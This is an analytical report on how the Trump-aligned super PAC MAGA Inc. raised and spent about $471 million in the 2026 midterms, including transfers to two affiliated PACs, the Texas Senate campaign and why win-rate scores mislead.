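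EconoTimes' *Trump-Aligned MAGA Inc. Had Less Than $3.5 Million After Midterm Spending* (2026), relying on other outlets, puts MAGA Inc.'s balance at nearly $416 million at the end of August. That may be right, but the group's July report lists almost the same number, $415,997,638.17, as the subtotal of opening cash and receipts before any spending, so someone may have copied the wrong line.

Reports also give two totals for MAGA Inc.'s spending on the midterms. Most outlets used $471 million, while Parks (2026), in *MAGA Inc. blew $479.69 million on midterm losses*, used a figure about $8.5 million higher. The difference is almost exactly what MAGA Inc. spent in 2025, so the higher total seems to cover both years. Both totals include overheads as well as campaign spending.

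The Winklevoss twins gave MAGA Inc. $10 million in June, one of the year's largest known gifts. Singh (2026), in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc builds stockpile of more than $400 million*, reported that Jared Isaacman gave another $1 million that month, when he was already running NASA. GEO Reentry Services, part of the private prison company GEO Group, had given $3.4 million by the end of July. PaidForPolitics lists Miriam Adelson, the widow of Sheldon Adelson, right after Foris DAX among the committee's biggest donors for the two-year cycle. The committee also earned $4.1 million in bank interest in the first seven months, more than twice the cost of the Tennessee campaign.

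Trump had talked about using the fund in the 2028 presidential election, but hardly any of it is left. According to Raw Story's *Trump's political money machine is running on fumes* (2026), his leadership PAC, Never Surrender, still has almost $55 million. Save America has $170,598 and owes nearly $7.8 million, mostly in legal bills.

### The cost of waiting until September

Republican lawmakers had wanted the money sooner. On 2 September, Kalra (2026) reported in *Trump’s Super PAC Is Running Midterm Ads* that MAGA Inc. was finally on the air, but that its advertisements were all about Trump. Three days later, the Associated Press' *MAGA Inc. to spend $10 million in Texas Senate race* (2026) called the Texas campaign the group's first significant spending in a premier general-election contest.

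The delay may have raised advertising costs for some Republicans. Raw Story's *Massive Trump blunder left GOP paying sky-high ad rates in final stretch* (2026) relays a Daily Mail report that Republicans had to pay 11 times as much for advertisements as Democrats because Trump held on to the money. Booking late usually costs more, but the factor of 11 is a poor measure of what the delay cost. Federal law makes television stations offer candidates their lowest rates in the 60 days before a general election, and super PACs don't get that discount. If the report compares a Republican super PAC with Democratic candidates' campaigns, much of the gap would have existed even if MAGA Inc. had booked earlier.

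### Why only $42.4 million appears as independent expenditures

MAGA Inc. reported $42,406,512.16 of its 2026 spending as independent expenditures and the remaining $428,797,987.89 on line 29, the catch-all line. The independent expenditures alone would suggest that only about 9% of the spending went to campaigning.

Most of the difference is money MAGA Inc. gave to other committees. If it gives $10 million to a second super PAC, which buys advertisements against a Senate candidate, the second group reports an independent expenditure and MAGA Inc. reports an "other disbursement". Super PACs may give each other unlimited sums because the recipient must also spend the money independently.

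Greenwood (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*, added up the transfers to two affiliated groups. Together with the totals in the December report, his figures give this breakdown:

| Use of the money in 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to No Going Back PAC | about $265 million | 56% |
| Transfers to Safety & Affordability PAC | about $61.5 million | 13% |
| Independent expenditures | $42.4 million | 9% |
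| Everything else | about $102 million | 22% |

The last row includes smaller gifts to other Republican groups, such as $1.45 million for the Congressional Leadership Fund and $1 million for the Freedom Caucus Fund, the political arm of a group of very conservative House members. It also includes polling, field work and most of the spending on text messages. It probably includes the advertisements about Trump, since he wasn't a candidate, and it may include the "Patriotic Ads" that he said MAGA Inc. would help fund.

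Greenwood reports that MAGA Inc. spent $31 million with a digital advertising firm, Momentum Digital Strategy, in the second half of October, in favour of a long list of Republican candidates. Yet the committee reported only $7.8 million in independent expenditures for the whole period from 15 October, and $7.2 million of that paid another firm for advertising against one Democrat in Texas. The rest of the Momentum money could be among the other disbursements on Line 29, about $59 million of which did not go to political groups in that period. If the $31 million figure is right, nearly all of it paid for something that MAGA Inc. did not classify as calling for anyone's election. It could have bought advertisements that praised candidates without asking for votes, but the total alone doesn't show whether it did.

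### No Going Back and Safety & Affordability

No Going Back PAC dates from September 2026, according to Greenwood. MAGA Inc. had sent it $200 million by mid-October and sent another $65 million between 16 and 26 October. Safety & Affordability PAC, which is about as new, received $25 million by mid-October and $36.5 million between 19 and 27 October.

Greenwood describes both groups as affiliated with Trump, and Legum (2026), in *MAGA Inc.’s audacious new ads*, calls No Going Back a spinoff of MAGA Inc. Neither writer names the people who ran the two groups. Each group must name a treasurer when it registers, but the treasurer may have no say in which candidates the group attacks.

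Shepherd (2026), in *Mystery PAC tied to Donald Trump spends big in Maine’s 2nd District*, reported on 11 September that Safety & Affordability had reserved $4.4 million of advertising in the House race between the Republican Paul LePage and the Democrat Matt Dunlap. A new committee does not have to disclose its donors until its first report is due, so reporters and voters who looked it up that week would have found no list of them.

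Advertising reservations suggest that the campaign grew quickly. MAGA Inc. and No Going Back had reserved over $81 million by 14 September, according to *How Trump is spending his $400 million war chest* (Legum, 2026). Three days later, *Trump’s Super PACs Are About to Flood the Midterms* (O'Brien, 2026) put the planned spending of Trump's super PACs at more than $130 million. Groups can cancel or move reservations, so these figures show planned rather than actual spending.

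Legum, whose newsletter leans left, examined three of No Going Back's early advertisements and found their claims false:

- In New Hampshire, the group attacked Chris Pappas, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, for voting against money for rural hospitals. He had voted against Trump's 2025 budget bill. It created a $50 billion rural health fund but cut Medicaid spending in rural areas by an estimated $137 billion over ten years.
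- In Georgia, it said Senator Jon Ossoff had voted to raise taxes on working families by over $16 billion. He had voted for a minimum tax on profitable corporations. The figure comes from an estimate of how much of that tax would eventually reach individuals through lower wages and share prices.
- In North Carolina, it linked a killing to former governor Roy Cooper's settlement on releasing prisoners early. The man charged with the killing had left prison in November 2020, three months before Cooper's administration signed the settlement.

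The Georgia claim has some basis, because many economists think workers bear part of a corporate tax. But a viewer would take the claim to mean a tax on wages. The North Carolina claim is the hardest to defend, because the dates rule it out.

Legum also argues that Trump's operation used a new group everywhere except Texas because advertisements must say who paid for them, and MAGA Inc.'s name would have put off voters in competitive states. This theory fits the choice of Texas, a Republican state, as the exception, and the names of the new groups, particularly Safety & Affordability. But organisers have other reasons to set up separate committees, such as giving each one its own staff and set of races, and nobody involved has confirmed the theory. MAGA Inc. did spend small sums under its own name against dozens of Democrats outside Texas.

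### Counting the transferred money once

MAGA Inc. paid out $471.2 million, including transfers of $265 million to No Going Back and $61.5 million to Safety & Affordability. Adding the three committees' spending together would give almost $798 million, but that total counts the $326.5 million in transfers twice, first when MAGA Inc. sends it and again when the affiliates spend it.

The correct total for the three groups excludes transfers between them and counts only what each paid to outsiders. MAGA Inc. paid outsiders about $145 million. If the affiliates spent everything they received from MAGA Inc. and had no other donors, the three groups together spent $471 million, the same amount MAGA Inc. reported alone.

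The money MAGA Inc. transferred to its affiliates largely went into advertising. According to Inquisitr's *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, MAGA Inc. and its two affiliates paid more than $215 million to Del Ray Media and $103.2 million to MHB Media. Both firms buy advertising time, and Del Ray passed much of its money on to local television stations. MAGA Inc. could have supplied at most $145 million of the roughly $318 million total directly, so the affiliates must have paid at least $173 million.

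Trump wrote on 20 October that his operation had already spent more than $300 million on advertising, voter contact, rallies and other work. That is close to the $300.5 million MAGA Inc. reported disbursing by 14 October, but about $225 million of that went to the two affiliates, which may not have spent it all by then.

### The Texas campaign and the election results

MAGA Inc.'s largest direct campaign was in the Texas Senate race, for a seat Republicans had long considered safe. It spent $30.1 million against the Democrat, James Talarico, who won, and $7.5 million for the Republican, Ken Paxton. The $37.6 million total was almost four times the $10 million first announced and 89% of the independent expenditures MAGA Inc. reported for the year.

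The next-largest sum for a 2026 race was far smaller, $828,000 for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. MAGA Inc. also spent between $190,000 and $360,000 against each of three Democratic Senate candidates, Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Josh Turek in Iowa, all of whom won. It spent another $200,000 on text messages opposing Representative Don Davis of North Carolina, who also won.

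Democrats took both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They gained nine Senate seats, for a total of 56 out of 100. On 3 December, the day MAGA Inc. filed its report, they won their 260th House seat after a close race in Minnesota. Greenwood calls their House majority the largest since 1990.

The president's party usually loses ground in midterms. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted nine months before the vote that it had gained House seats only twice since 1938. The New York Times attributed Republican losses across the country in 2026 to discontent with Trump and to high petrol prices caused by the war with Iran, according to Inquisitr.

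### What the 1% figure measures

PaidForPolitics calculates that 1% of the $41.3 million MAGA Inc. spent on 66 general-election races that have been called backed the winner. PaidForPolitics treats money spent against a candidate as support for the opponent, so the $30.1 million spent against Talarico counts as a loss.

The score depends almost entirely on the Texas race, which accounts for $37.6 million of the $41.3 million, or 91%. If Paxton had won by a single vote and every other result had stayed the same, the score would have been about 92%. Outside Texas, MAGA Inc. spent roughly $3.7 million across 65 races, and about a tenth of that money backed winners. That is a poor record, but those races account for less than 1% of the year's spending.

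The score leaves out all the advertising that No Going Back and Safety & Affordability bought, because those groups reported it themselves. The $41.3 million is only 9% of what MAGA Inc. disbursed in 2026. A score for all three groups could well be higher or lower than 1%, although a high one is unlikely given how many competitive races Democrats won. The score also excludes the Tennessee special election, which would raise it to about 5%.

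Even a complete record of wins and losses would not show whether the money changed any votes. Groups like MAGA Inc. choose races that are close or going badly, since spending on a safe seat would be a waste. Texas attracted $37.6 million because Republicans feared losing it. A super PAC that backs the most endangered candidates can therefore have a low win rate even if its spending helps them.

A win can also give a misleading picture of what the spending achieved. MAGA Inc. would have a 100% win rate in Tennessee, although the Republican margin there fell by about 12 points. Its money may have prevented a worse result for Van Epps or made no difference. In Texas, it may have narrowed Talarico's lead without closing it.

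The same objection applies to totals of money "wasted" on losing candidates. Fiallo (2026) reported in *Trump Humiliated as Numbers Guru Exposes Huge Election Money Pit* that Republicans had spent over $1 billion on races they lost. The party lost so widely that almost any large Republican spender would look bad by this measure.

A MAGA Inc. spokesperson said during the campaign that the spending had kept races competitive. That is possible, but there is no estimate of how the candidates would have done without the money. Researchers could try to produce one by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters see different amounts of advertising. They would have to include spending by both parties and all three of Trump's groups. A small effect might still matter in a close race, but no advertising campaign could be expected to overcome a swing that cost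 Republicans nine Senate seats.

### Why nobody can match a donor to an advertisement

MAGA Inc. had less than $3.5 million left in late November, so it must have spent nearly all its donors' money. The filings do not show which donations paid for which purchases, because every donation went into the same non-contribution account, together with the interest, and every payment came out of it.

The filings don't show whether Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million helped pay for the campaign against Talarico, because that depends on an arbitrary assumption about which dollars were spent first. MAGA Inc. began 2026 with $304.4 million and disbursed $300.5 million by 14 October. If it spent the oldest money first, donors from 2025, including the Brockmans, paid for almost everything up to that date, and donors from 2026 paid for the last few weeks. If it spent the newest money first, the earlier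 donors paid for nearly all of those last few weeks.

One could instead assign each donor a share of all the committee's spending. The Brockmans gave about 5% of the money the committee had taken in since the 2024 election, so their share of the Texas campaign would be about $2 million. This reasonably describes their contribution to the fund as a whole, but it does not mean that they chose the race or knew about it. Their gift arrived almost a year before MAGA Inc. announced its spending there.

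The transfers make the money even harder to trace. No Going Back has to name MAGA Inc. as the source of its $265 million, but not the people and companies that gave to MAGA Inc. No Going Back then paid media firms, which bought time on many stations. The filings would not show whether a donor had privately asked for a gift to go to a particular race.

Crypto.com had business before the regulators of prediction markets, and the Brockmans said they cared about AI policy, but the three No Going Back advertisements that Legum examined were about hospitals, taxes and crime.
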